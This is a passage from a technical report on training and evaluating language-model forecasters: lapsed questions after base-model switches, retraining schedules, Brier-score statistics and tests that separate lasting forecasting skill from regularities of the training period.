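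There is little evidence that lessons from resolved questions improve forecasts on new ones. In ForecastGym, models kept notes between forecasts on the same question. The notes mainly made the forecasts steadier, and forecasts made with them scored about as well as those made by rereading all the evidence, with half the input tokens. General instructions can also have side effects. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, when Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) told models to start from a prior of 50%, the true yes-rate of their biology questions, calibration improved modestly but discrimination got worse.

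### How a newer base model uses up questions

A newer base model has more recent knowledge, but it makes many of the developer's training questions unusable. Suppose the current model's cutoff is the end of January, and the developer gathers 1,300 questions a month from February onwards. At the start of October, the developer switches to a successor whose cutoff is the end of July.

| Prediction dates | Questions | For the model with a January cutoff | For the successor with a July cutoff |
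|---|---|---|---|
| February to July | 7,800 | Honest forecasts | Lapsed |
| August and September | 2,600 | Honest forecasts | Honest forecasts |

Switching to a newer base model immediately makes all six months of questions unusable, because the newer model may have been trained on text that reveals the answers. Even a question asked in mid-July that resolved in August is affected, because the training data may cover events in late July.

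The 2,600 newer questions come from the two months between the successor's cutoff and its release, and many haven't resolved yet. If each question takes 30 days to resolve, about 1,300 are ready for training at the start of October. If each takes 90 days, none are ready until the end of October. If a new base model comes out every six months with the same two-month gap, the number of newer questions grows from 2,600 to 10,400, then drops back to 2,600 at the next release. Recalibration only fits a slope and an intercept, which takes a few hundred resolved questions, so the developer can recalibrate a new base model long before there is enough data to train it.

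Training on lapsed questions can reward a model for remembering outcomes. Suppose an event happened, and in two rollouts the model remembers it and forecasts 98%, while in two others it weighs the articles and forecasts a reasonable 60%. The first two rollouts get an advantage of about +0.08 and the other two get about −0.08. The update reinforces recall and extreme confidence, neither of which helps with events that haven't happened yet.

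Models don't remember every outcome, however. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without any articles. All four Claude models tested scored slightly worse on events from before the end of 2024, which preceded their cutoffs, than on events from after June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.196 on the older events and 0.186 on the newer ones (lower is better). If the two sets were about equally difficult, the models can't have recalled most of the older outcomes. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Li and colleagues call the newer set "post-cutoff" but their table lists cutoffs after June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, one as late as January 2026.

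#### Can lapsed questions be rescued?

In the position paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue against simply keeping an older model, because newer models are more capable and know more about recent trends. They also warn that a model trained only on questions from after its cutoff may learn patterns specific to that period. For example, a model trained on economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a recession. They propose two ways to use older events, but test neither on general forecasting.

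One proposal is to train on events that the model recalls poorly. For example, a model may know about two products but not remember which sold better, so the developer can ask it to predict which did. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Untrained agents did no better than chance. After training on 7,000 pairs, a model that could retrieve earlier papers was right 77% of the time on 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such training improves forecasts of other kinds of events.

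Applying the same idea to ordinary yes/no questions would distort the yes-rate if events that happened are easier to recall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 lapsed questions resolved yes, and the model recalls 60% of the yes outcomes but only 20% of the no outcomes. Dropping the questions it recalls leaves 80 yes and 640 no, a yes-rate of 11% instead of 20%. Comparisons between two items avoid this because the developer can put the items in random order. But a model that can't recall an outcome may still recall its consequences, such as a company's later bankruptcy.

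The other proposal is to invent different outcomes for real events. The developer picks a date when the outcome was still uncertain, keeps the real articles up to that date, and has a language model write later articles that lead to the opposite result. For a rocket launch that succeeded, the invented articles might report engine trouble. The forecaster can't rely on memory, because the remembered outcome is sometimes wrong.

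Training on invented articles passes the writing model's assumptions about the world to the forecaster. If engine trouble nearly always leads to failure in those articles, the forecaster will learn that pattern, whether or not it is true. Lee and colleagues suggest using a model's own forecast at the split to decide how often to include such events, so that the overall frequencies stay realistic. This works only if the forecast is right. If the model gives 60% to launches that succeed 40% of the time, the training will reinforce its mistake. And if the forecaster can recognise invented articles, it can recall the real outcome and answer the opposite. Lee and colleagues recommend checking that the style matches real news, which reduces this risk but can miss subtler clues.

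Until someone tests these proposals on later events, questions from after the cutoff remain the safer training data. The older model can still be trained on the lapsed questions.

### A trained older model or a newer untrained one?

Astral Codex Ten estimates in passing, without giving data or a method, that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasters. This estimate doesn't measure what training adds. According to its article *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a specialised forecaster is usually a frontier model with a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that the best systems combine models from several companies, and that Mantic gives its AI paywalled datasets.

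A developer can move a scaffold to a new base model almost immediately, but has to repeat any training. If training gave a six-month lead, and gathering questions, training and testing took four months, the finished model would be only two months ahead of the latest general models.

Direct comparisons show trained models slightly ahead of untrained ones from around the same time or somewhat later. In the Thinking Machines post described earlier, training lifted GPT-OSS-120B marginally above Gemini 3 Pro when both used Mantic's research, though the training and test periods overlapped. Without Mantic's research and tools, training added about 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never matched the score of the untrained one that had them.

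*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an open model with 3 billion active parameters on about 2,100 questions. The model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost per question. That lead is tiny, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 have since come out. The most reliable gains were in calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and in the share of questions answered, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Recalibration might have achieved much of the improvement in calibration error without training, so a fair comparison would recalibrate each model separately.

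Igoe and colleagues found a larger advantage for training, on a different task. They gave models results from published biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Their best trained version of Qwen3-30B had an AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.752 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Recalibration can't close a gap in AUC. The researchers say that recalibration isn't a substitute for training because it needs known outcomes, but their training also used known outcomes for 96,000 hypotheses.

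The advantage depended on training questions being like the test questions. When Igoe and colleagues trained on two fields of biology and tested on a third, calibration carried over but discrimination didn't. A trained older model is therefore most likely to outperform a newer general model when the developer has thousands of resolved questions like those users ask. For a broad and changing mix of questions, the newer model may be better.

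A newer model isn't always a better forecaster. Li and colleagues found no significant improvement between successive Claude versions, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1. Their test gave the models no articles, so it may have missed improvements in using evidence. Newer models did better in studies that supplied information. In *LEAF* (2026), Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.6, and Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model they tested, was also the best.

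The developer can run the trained model and the newer one on the same open questions, giving both the same articles and correcting each model's forecasts separately. If their scores are close, a weighted average may do better than either. When Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts, it took two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model can stay in service while the developer collects questions for training the newer one.

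### Schedules and triggers

A developer can update the forecaster at fixed intervals or when worsening scores trigger an update. A trigger seems more efficient because it avoids unnecessary updates, but it can react to noise or miss a slow change. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simple linear classifier. Each simulated stream had 10,000 examples, with a change starting halfway through and a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One trigger responded when the recent error rate passed a threshold. Another, ADWIN, detected a statistically clear difference in error between two parts of a recent window. The table shows average accuracy after the change for classifiers that stayed frozen between retrainings.

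| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best for sudden and gradual changes. Depending on the settings, the error threshold used 66–77% of its retraining budget on noise before anything had changed, and ADWIN often missed gradual change. The triggers did slightly better than the fixed schedule when conditions alternated between two states, but that difference wasn't statistically clear. When the classifier also learned from every new example, the choice of policy made no practical difference.

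A language model differs from a linear classifier in many ways, and the strict limit on retrainings made false alarms especially harmful. But Dasari's classifier received the right answer immediately after each prediction, while a forecaster on 90-day questions gets its scores three months later, which puts triggers at a greater disadvantage.

The schedule also has to allow for the time an update takes. In Dasari's simulation, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps but took 520, so every other retraining was skipped. Similarly, if updates are scheduled monthly but each takes five weeks to train and check, and only one can run at a time, the developer will release an update every two months.

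#### How often to retrain

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of errors over a whole period. They warn that methods based on detecting change retrain far too often when retraining is expensive. Their method predicts how well the current model and a retrained one would perform, and allows for uncertainty in those predictions. It did better than existing methods on seven classification datasets.

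A simple version of this trade-off gives a rule for schedules. Suppose the Brier score worsens by 0.002 with each month since the last update, and that the developer considers one update as costly as a Brier score that is worse by c for one month. With an update every m months, the average monthly cost is

0.001m + c/m.

The best interval between updates is √(c/0.001) months, where c is the cost of an update. If c is 0.004, the developer should update every two months. If c is 0.036, nine times as much, the developer should update every six months, a third as often. This is one reason to refit a correction most often, retrain the model less often, and change the base model least often.

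#### False alarms

Suppose a developer scores 100 questions a month and retrains whenever the Brier score is at least 0.020 worse than its long-run average. With the standard error of 0.024 given earlier, a forecaster that hasn't changed would trigger retraining in about 20% of months and would have a 93% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Requiring two such months in a row cuts the monthly rate to 4% but delays retraining by a month when the forecaster has actually got worse.

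A better trigger is a comparison of the current forecaster with a newer model on the same questions. Under the earlier assumption about score differences, the standard error of this comparison is 0.010. If the two models are equally good, the newer one will appear better by at least 0.020 in about 2% of months, and this will happen at least once in 24% of years. The comparison also shows whether switching would help, whereas a bad month for the current model could mean only that the questions were hard.

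A comparison of these options becomes less useful as it ages. Thomas and colleagues found that the error in predicting next month's performance on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, more than doubles as the evaluation used for the prediction ages from one month to twelve. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison on a schedule, even if no alarm has gone off.

Some triggers don't depend on noisy scores, and the developer can respond to them immediately. If the search service stops returning recent articles, the developer can replace it. If a government falls, the developer can add a lesson about the new one. If a company releases a new base model, the developer can test it on questions that are still open.

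## Testing for lasting skill rather than recent regularities

A trained forecaster's scores can improve because the model has learned a lasting skill in using evidence, such as giving rumours less weight or noticing how little time remains before a deadline. That skill should still help next year, and on topics absent from its training. But scores can also improve because the model has learned regularities of the training period, such as current yes-rates, the habits of question writers and who was in office. These improve its forecasts only until they go out of date.

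The two explanations predict different results in several tests.

| Test | Lasting skill | Recent regularities |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from later months | The advantage over the untrained model holds | The advantage fades |
| Topics absent from training | Much of the advantage remains | Little remains |
| The same questions without any articles | The advantage shrinks | Most of it remains |
| Comparison with a recalibrated untrained model | The trained model is still clearly ahead | Much of the lead disappears |

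Training probably produces both lasting skill and reliance on recent regularities, so tests should measure how much of the advantage lasts. Some lasting habits have little to do with evidence. A model that has learned to avoid answering 0% or 100% may keep that advantage for years, but recalibration could provide it with less compute.

### Why one test period can't decide

Suppose an untrained model's forecasts are all 16 percentage points too high. Lowering every forecast by 16 points improves the expected Brier score by 0.16², or about 0.025, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B gained from training in the first section's example. The order of the forecasts stays the same, so AUC doesn't change. A Brier gain of this size could therefore come entirely from correcting the yes-rate, so developers need to report calibration and discrimination separately.

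*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) measures discrimination and calibration separately for models that forecast about 350 Polymarket questions live between January and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same Brier score (0.1945 and 0.1960). Claude was better at discrimination (0.065 compared with 0.059), and Gemini had the lower calibration error (0.005 compared with 0.011). These differences may be noise. With 350 forecasts in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a measured calibration error of about 0.005 by chance alone.

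Calibration alone can also mislead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope, which makes her perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. His Brier score is lower, and therefore better (0.0085 compared with 0.0099), but his measured calibration is worse because 20% of the front-runners won when he had forecast 10%.

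Better discrimination is stronger evidence of skill, but a model can also achieve it by learning recent regularities. If it has learned that a government currently wins its votes, it will rank questions about those votes correctly until that government falls.

The scores for a whole period may also depend on one event. Suppose 100 questions all resolve yes if one party wins an election and no if the other does, and each party has an even chance. Answering 50% to all of them scores 0.25. Answering 90% scores either 0.01 or 0.81, with equal probability, so it does worse on average (0.41) but has an even chance of a near-perfect score. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top scorer among many models may have got there through such a gamble. They recommend testing on several separate periods, with different prediction dates as well as different resolution dates, so that the same election doesn't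 decide them all. A model that gambles this way in four such periods has only a one-in-sixteen chance of winning every time.

Training sets have the same limitation. Ten thousand questions from one presidential term show the model the consequences of only one election result.

### What Mantic's study can show

In Mantic's experiment, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026 as *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 38.6 to 45.8. But the training questions date from before, during and after the test period of April to June 2025, so the gain could reflect regularities of that period rather than lasting skill.

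For each question, research agents gathered material and stored a summary as a fixed prompt. The model described several scenarios, each with a probability distribution over when the event would happen, and gave each scenario a weight. The weighted combination gave the chance of the event happening before the deadline. The reward was based on the Brier score, but the test used the Metaculus baseline score, which for one question is

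100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

Mantic reports a score of 22.3 for answering every test question with 18.8%, the yes-rate of the previous quarter's tournament. We can infer the test set's yes-rate, b, from this score. A forecast of 18.8% scores 70.0 on each question that resolves no and −141.1 on each that resolves yes, so 70.0 − 211.1b = 22.3, and b is about 0.226. The best constant forecast would have scored 22.9, only 0.6 points more than the previous quarter's rate did.

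The untrained model already scored well above any constant forecast. Still, a forecaster that switched from answering 37% every time to 23% would gain about 7 points, as much as Mantic's model did. Mantic reports neither AUC nor calibration error, so its result doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting forecasts that were too high on average. The trained model's large share of Mantic's best combination of forecasters doesn't settle this, because if the other models forecast too high, adding a model with lower forecasts helps even if it contributes no new information.

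#### What the overlap could inflate

The overlap mainly helps the trained model learn regularities. Its training questions include some from the test quarter, so it could learn how often that quarter's questions resolved yes and how particular disputes were developing. A training question about one tariff deadline might share a cause with a test question about another. Training questions from later in 2025 may also add the hindsight discussed earlier.

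Mantic's controls rule out simple recall of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge cutoff precedes the training questions, the test questions weren't in the training set, and the competing models' cutoffs precede the tournament.

Without Mantic's research and tools, the model gained 3 points instead of 7. A model doesn't need articles to learn a yes-rate, so the larger gain with research suggests that training also improved its use of evidence. But the extra gain could also have come from learning to use the scenario tool better, or to spot hints of the outcome in research that the agents gathered after the event.

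None of these controls tests whether the gain lasts beyond the training period. In their Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues at least tested only on questions from after that period, as did Thinking Machines in its public training recipe. Mantic could do the same by scoring its model on questions asked since January 2026.

To measure the effect of the overlap, Mantic could train one model only on questions that resolved before April 2025. If the 10,000 training questions are spread evenly from August 2024 to December 2025, about 4,700 would qualify. To control for the smaller training set, Mantic could train a second model on 4,700 questions from the whole period. If the second model improved much more than the first on the spring 2025 test, the overlap inflated the original result.

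### Scoring every checkpoint on every later month

In a more decisive test, the developer freezes a checkpoint at the end of each month and scores it on the questions asked in every later month. Thomas and colleagues used a similar grid of training and test years to study text prediction. The invented results below show how much each checkpoint improves on the untrained model's Brier score.

| Checkpoint | April questions | May questions | June questions | July questions |
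|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| End of April | | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| End of May | | | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| End of June | | | | 0.024 |

All the checkpoints had a smaller advantage in June, probably because that month's questions left less room for improvement. This makes the March checkpoint, in the top row, seem to get much worse in June and then partly recover. Comparing checkpoints within a column removes this effect, because they are tested on the same questions. Within columns, the advantage falls by 0.002 to 0.003 for each extra month of a checkpoint's age.

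In a rolling system, however, newer checkpoints have also had more training. The grid therefore needs some comparison models:

- The untrained base model reads the same articles as the checkpoints. Subtracting its score removes much of the change in question difficulty.
- A recalibrated base model uses a slope and intercept fitted to the outcomes the checkpoint trained on. If it does as well as the checkpoint, training added little beyond a correction to the probabilities.
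- A model trained on older questions only has the same number of questions and updates as the checkpoint. At 1,300 questions a month, the developer could train one model on February and March and another on May and June, each with 2,600 questions. If they do equally well in July, recent questions gave no special benefit.

The developer should also recalibrate the checkpoint and the base model every month and compare them again. If the checkpoint's advantage stops fading, only its calibration had gone out of date, and the developer can correct that without retraining.

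#### Flat, fading and crossing curves

The next table shows how the advantage of one frozen checkpoint could change over a year. In the mixed case, lasting skill contributes 0.012, and recent regularities contribute 0.013 at first, an amount that halves every three months.

| What the model learned | At release | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting skill only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
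| A mixture | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Regularities that halve in value every 3 months | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| A yes-rate that goes out of date | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.006 | −0.013 |

The last row assumes that the untrained model always answers 36% and the trained model always answers 20%, while the true yes-rate rises from 20% by one percentage point a month. The curve crosses zero when the yes-rate passes 28%, halfway between the two forecasts, and from then on the trained model does worse than the untrained one. At six months this row looks the same as the one above it, so a short test could not distinguish a harmless loss of advantage from one that will soon become harmful.

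A flat curve is consistent with lasting skill, but it could also mean that the yes-rate and the other regularities the model learned happened not to change. A curve that levels off above zero suggests a mixture of lasting skill and recent regularities, provided the trained model also stays ahead of the recalibrated base model. The curve could also rise. If the untrained model relies more on its memory and the trained one relies more on articles, the gap between them could grow with time since their shared cutoff.

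#### How many questions?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

7.85 × s² ÷ δ²

independent questions, where s is the standard deviation of the paired score differences. If s is 0.2, detecting a Brier difference of 0.01 takes about 3,100 questions.

Earlier examples assumed a standard deviation of 0.10 for the difference in Brier scores, which suits two similar versions of a model, but a trained model may differ more from its base. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that when two forecasts of an event differ by g and the event's true chance is q, the difference between their Brier scores has a variance of 4q(1 − q)g². For events with an even chance, the standard deviation is therefore 0.10 when forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points and 0.20 when they differ by 20.

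| True difference | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.20 | 0.20, with related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3,100 | 12,600 | 35,200 |
| 0.010 | 785 | 3,100 | 8,800 |
| 0.020 | 200 | 785 | 2,200 |

The last column assumes groups of ten questions with a correlation of 0.2 between their score differences, as in the FutureWorld example. These numbers are larger than those needed to make the difference equal two standard errors, because a true difference of exactly that size would reach the threshold only about half the time.

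In *Foresight Arena*, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market by 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036. That standard error implies a standard deviation of only 0.067 per question, which is small because the model's forecasts stayed fairly close to market prices. Even so, confirming a lead of 0.0049 would take about 1,500 independent questions.

Detecting a decline takes more data than detecting an advantage. If s is 0.2, showing that an advantage has shrunk by 0.01 between two periods takes about 6,300 questions in each, or nearly five months' supply at 1,300 a month. Comparing an old checkpoint with a new one on the same questions takes only 785 questions to detect a difference of 0.01, if their score differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. But the cells of the grid aren't separate experiments, because twelve checkpoints tested on the same 1,300 questions still provide only 1,300 outcomes.

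#### Keeping later information out

A checkpoint can't learn from events after it was frozen, so the developer can test it on later questions at any time without leakage through its weights. Search, however, can still leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got an article about how the Electoral College works. The article could be old, but a search engine would have been unlikely to connect it with that date before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Filtering out articles with late dates can't correct a ranking influenced by later events.

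Tao and colleagues avoid the problem by saving search results while questions are open. They hide results that show the question's own market price and choose at most one question per real-world event, which reduces the correlation between questions. A developer could collect a batch like this each month and give the same saved results to every checkpoint and comparison model.

A backtest should include only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Suppose a developer's 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the year of the test can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found questions with similar problems in several published test sets.

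### Results that fill parts of the grid

Published tests cover only small parts of such a grid. For example, Chandak and colleagues followed trained models over four months of questions, which gives one short row per model.

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full design, but it updates written notes instead of weights. After each week's questions resolve, the system revises its notes on which factors predict outcomes and how confident to be, then uses the notes on the following week's questions. Revised notes did better than notes kept unchanged from the start, but they drew on more questions as well as more recent ones, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Comparisons within the same week matter because scores can vary widely between weeks. Without notes, one model's Brier score on the Prophet Arena benchmark ranged from 0.130 to 0.175 over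 four weeks.

The blog post *We Should Be Scaling RL on Forecasting* describes trained versions of DeepSeek V3.1 that improved steadily on 100 Metaculus questions from spring 2026. With a few exceptions, their training questions had resolved before the test questions opened. However, the developer changed the search tools and training data between checkpoints, and tested every checkpoint on the same period. The results therefore show that training can help on later questions, but not how long the benefit lasts. With 100 questions and a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 0.020.

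#### A vendor's live test

On July 25, 2025, Lightning Rod Labs, which sells trained forecasting models, tested its own Foresight-32B live on 251 Polymarket questions due to resolve within a month. Each question was priced between 5% and 95% and had at least $1,000 of trading. The model didn't see the prices. The company collected the outcomes on August 25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
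|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the untrained base | 0.253 | 19.2% |
| Foresight-32B | 0.199 | 6.0% |
| Market price | 0.170 | not given |

The test rules out leakage of the outcomes, and the improvement of 0.054 is unlikely to be luck, since it is about 2.6 standard errors even if the questions come in the correlated groups described above. But much of the improvement may come from better calibration, which accounts for about 0.033 of it if the calibration gap was the same size in every bin.

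Lightning Rod Labs doesn't report the yes-rate either. If fewer than 27% of the questions resolved yes, forecasting the yes-rate for every question would have beaten Foresight-32B. Because all the forecasts date from one day, the test covers only one cell of the grid. Both explanations predict an improvement soon after training.

Lightning Rod Labs also reports that Foresight-32B ranked first for sport on Prophet Arena in February 2026, and that a newer model, Foresight-v3, ranked first overall in March. If the February model had the same weights as the one tested in July, its strength in sport lasted at least six months. But a ranking against other companies' models doesn't measure the advantage over the untrained base, and Foresight-v3's success doesn't show that Foresight-32B's skill lasted.

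### When conditions change suddenly

Sudden changes are a harder test of the two explanations than ordinary months. The government in the earlier example holds 90% of its votes on time until it loses its majority, and 50% afterwards. If the untrained model always forecasts 70% and the trained model has learned to forecast 90%, the trained model's expected Brier score is better by 0.04 before the change and worse by 0.12 after it.

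If the model has instead learned to check whether a government has the votes it needs, it will read about the lost majority and lower its forecast. If it forecasts 55%, its expected Brier score is about 0.04 better than the untrained model's. The model's weights were last updated before the government lost its majority, so this recovery must come from using the articles.

To run this test, the developer lists changes such as new governments, ceasefires and revised election rules before looking at any scores, because choosing them afterwards makes it too easy to find examples that support either explanation. For each change, the developer scores the frozen checkpoint and the untrained model on related questions from the months before and after. Unrelated questions from the same months serve as a control, to show whether the checkpoint was getting worse generally.

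The number of changes matters more than the number of questions about each. A thousand questions about one fallen government mostly measure the effect of one event. With ten separate changes, the developer can count how many times the trained model stays ahead. If training made no difference, the trained model would be ahead after at least nine of the ten only about 1% of the time.

Because real changes are rare, the developer can also test the model on altered articles. Two prompts could be identical except that a majority is secure in one and lost in the other. A model that uses the evidence should give clearly different forecasts. This test checks only whether the forecast moves in the right direction, since nobody knows the true probability in an invented situation.

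### Transfer to other topics and tasks

A developer can test whether forecasting skill transfers between topics without waiting for the world to change. For example, the developer can train one model on every topic except elections and another on the same number of questions with elections included. On election questions, the first model's advantage over the base model measures how much skill carried over from other topics, and the difference between the two trained models measures how much training on elections added.

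When Igoe and colleagues did something similar in biology, calibration carried over to a new field but discrimination didn't. That result counts against a general skill of weighing evidence, but not against lasting knowledge of a field. Learning how courts schedule hearings may improve a model's forecasts about courts for years, even though it doesn't help the model forecast football.

Transfer can also depend on the training target. *We Should Be Scaling RL on Forecasting* reports that training on the prices of busy prediction markets quickly improved forecasts on those markets but transferred poorly to other questions. It suggests that because heavily traded questions attract a lot of online commentary, the model learns to look for someone else's forecast instead of reasoning independently. Tool-use habits transferred better. Models trained with as few as three tool calls could make good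 use of ten, and a model trained on archived web pages won a few hundred dollars in live competitions in March 2026.

Results on other formats are mixed. Han and colleagues argue that FutureWorld's gains on formats absent from training show a general improvement, but those gains could partly reflect better instruction-following. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* describes a small live test in autumn 2025 of a bot using a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's o4-mini. It scored higher than a simpler bot on numeric questions (14.59 points against 9.25) but lower on yes/no questions (−0.7 against 2.4). The bots also differed in how they organised their research, and the author has only low to medium confidence in the results.

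### Does the model use the evidence?

A developer can look for better use of evidence within one period by checking whether forecasts improve more when more new evidence appears. *Forecast-Dojo* measures how much new evidence appears between successive forecasts of the same event. Agents' Brier scores improved by an average of 0.007 in the quarter of cases with the least new evidence and 0.071 in the quarter with the most. Models without search tools hardly improved in either group.

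The developer could run a trained model and its base model through the same test. If the trained model learned to use evidence, its lead over the base should grow most when important news arrives. If it learned only how often questions resolve yes, its lead should be about the same with or without news. New evidence often arrives shortly before a question resolves, so the test should compare questions with similar time remaining.

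Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders to break this activity into features that people can often interpret. Some features were associated with awareness of the date, and others with look-ahead bias, the use of later knowledge. Strengthening the date-awareness features substantially reduced look-ahead bias in a different domain while preserving general reasoning. Changing the look-ahead features had no effect, although they seemed the more obvious target. A developer could check whether forecasting training strengthens the date-awareness features, but stronger features would be only indirect evidence of better forecasting.

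#### Comparing the reasoning with what happened

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores a forecaster's evidence and reasoning separately from its answer. The benchmark has 345 resolved questions and 14,141 stored articles. The forecaster can read only articles from before a simulated prediction date. It gives a probability, cites its sources and, in some settings, draws a graph of the events it expects to matter.

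Another agent reads the news up to the resolution date and builds a reference graph of the events that led to the outcome. Source precision is the share of the forecaster's sources that also appear in the reference evidence. Key-event recall is the share of the five most important reference events that appear in the forecaster's graph with dates no more than seven days off.

The table shows averages for six models, after removing questions that opened before each model's knowledge cutoff.

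| Setting | Accuracy | Key-event recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.7% | no graph | no sources |
| Graph only | 56.6% | 4.9% | no sources |
| Search only | 68.8% | no graph | 62.9% |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 9.8% | 58.5% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 14.4% | 68.4% |

Removing the questions that opened before GPT-5.4's cutoff lowered its accuracy without tools from 69.2% on all 120 test questions to 52.7% on the remaining 55. It must therefore have answered about 83% of the removed questions correctly, probably with help from memory.

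When agents used both search and a graph, correct forecasts had a source precision of 62.6%, compared with 48.0% for incorrect ones. Chi and colleagues interpret this as a link between good evidence and correct answers. The difference could also arise because easy questions may have both clearer news coverage and more predictable outcomes. Comparing a model's answers to the same questions before and after training would remove this problem, but they didn't test the effect of forecasting training.

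The reference graphs are also imperfect. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of 492 events and found factual errors in 23%, such as wrong dates or sources that didn't support the event. Even a factually correct graph can be unfair to a forecaster, because it is built with hindsight. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will mostly discuss reasons why it won't happen. If it happens anyway, the reference graph will consist largely of events that she had good reason to think unlikely.

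These scores are therefore better suited to diagnosis than to training, because training on them could reward tidy reasoning, as DeepForecaster's rubric might. If AUC improves after training but the model's sources and key events don't, the developer should suspect that the gain comes from memory or regularities of the period. If only the sources and key events improve, the model is finding better evidence but not yet using it to make better forecasts.
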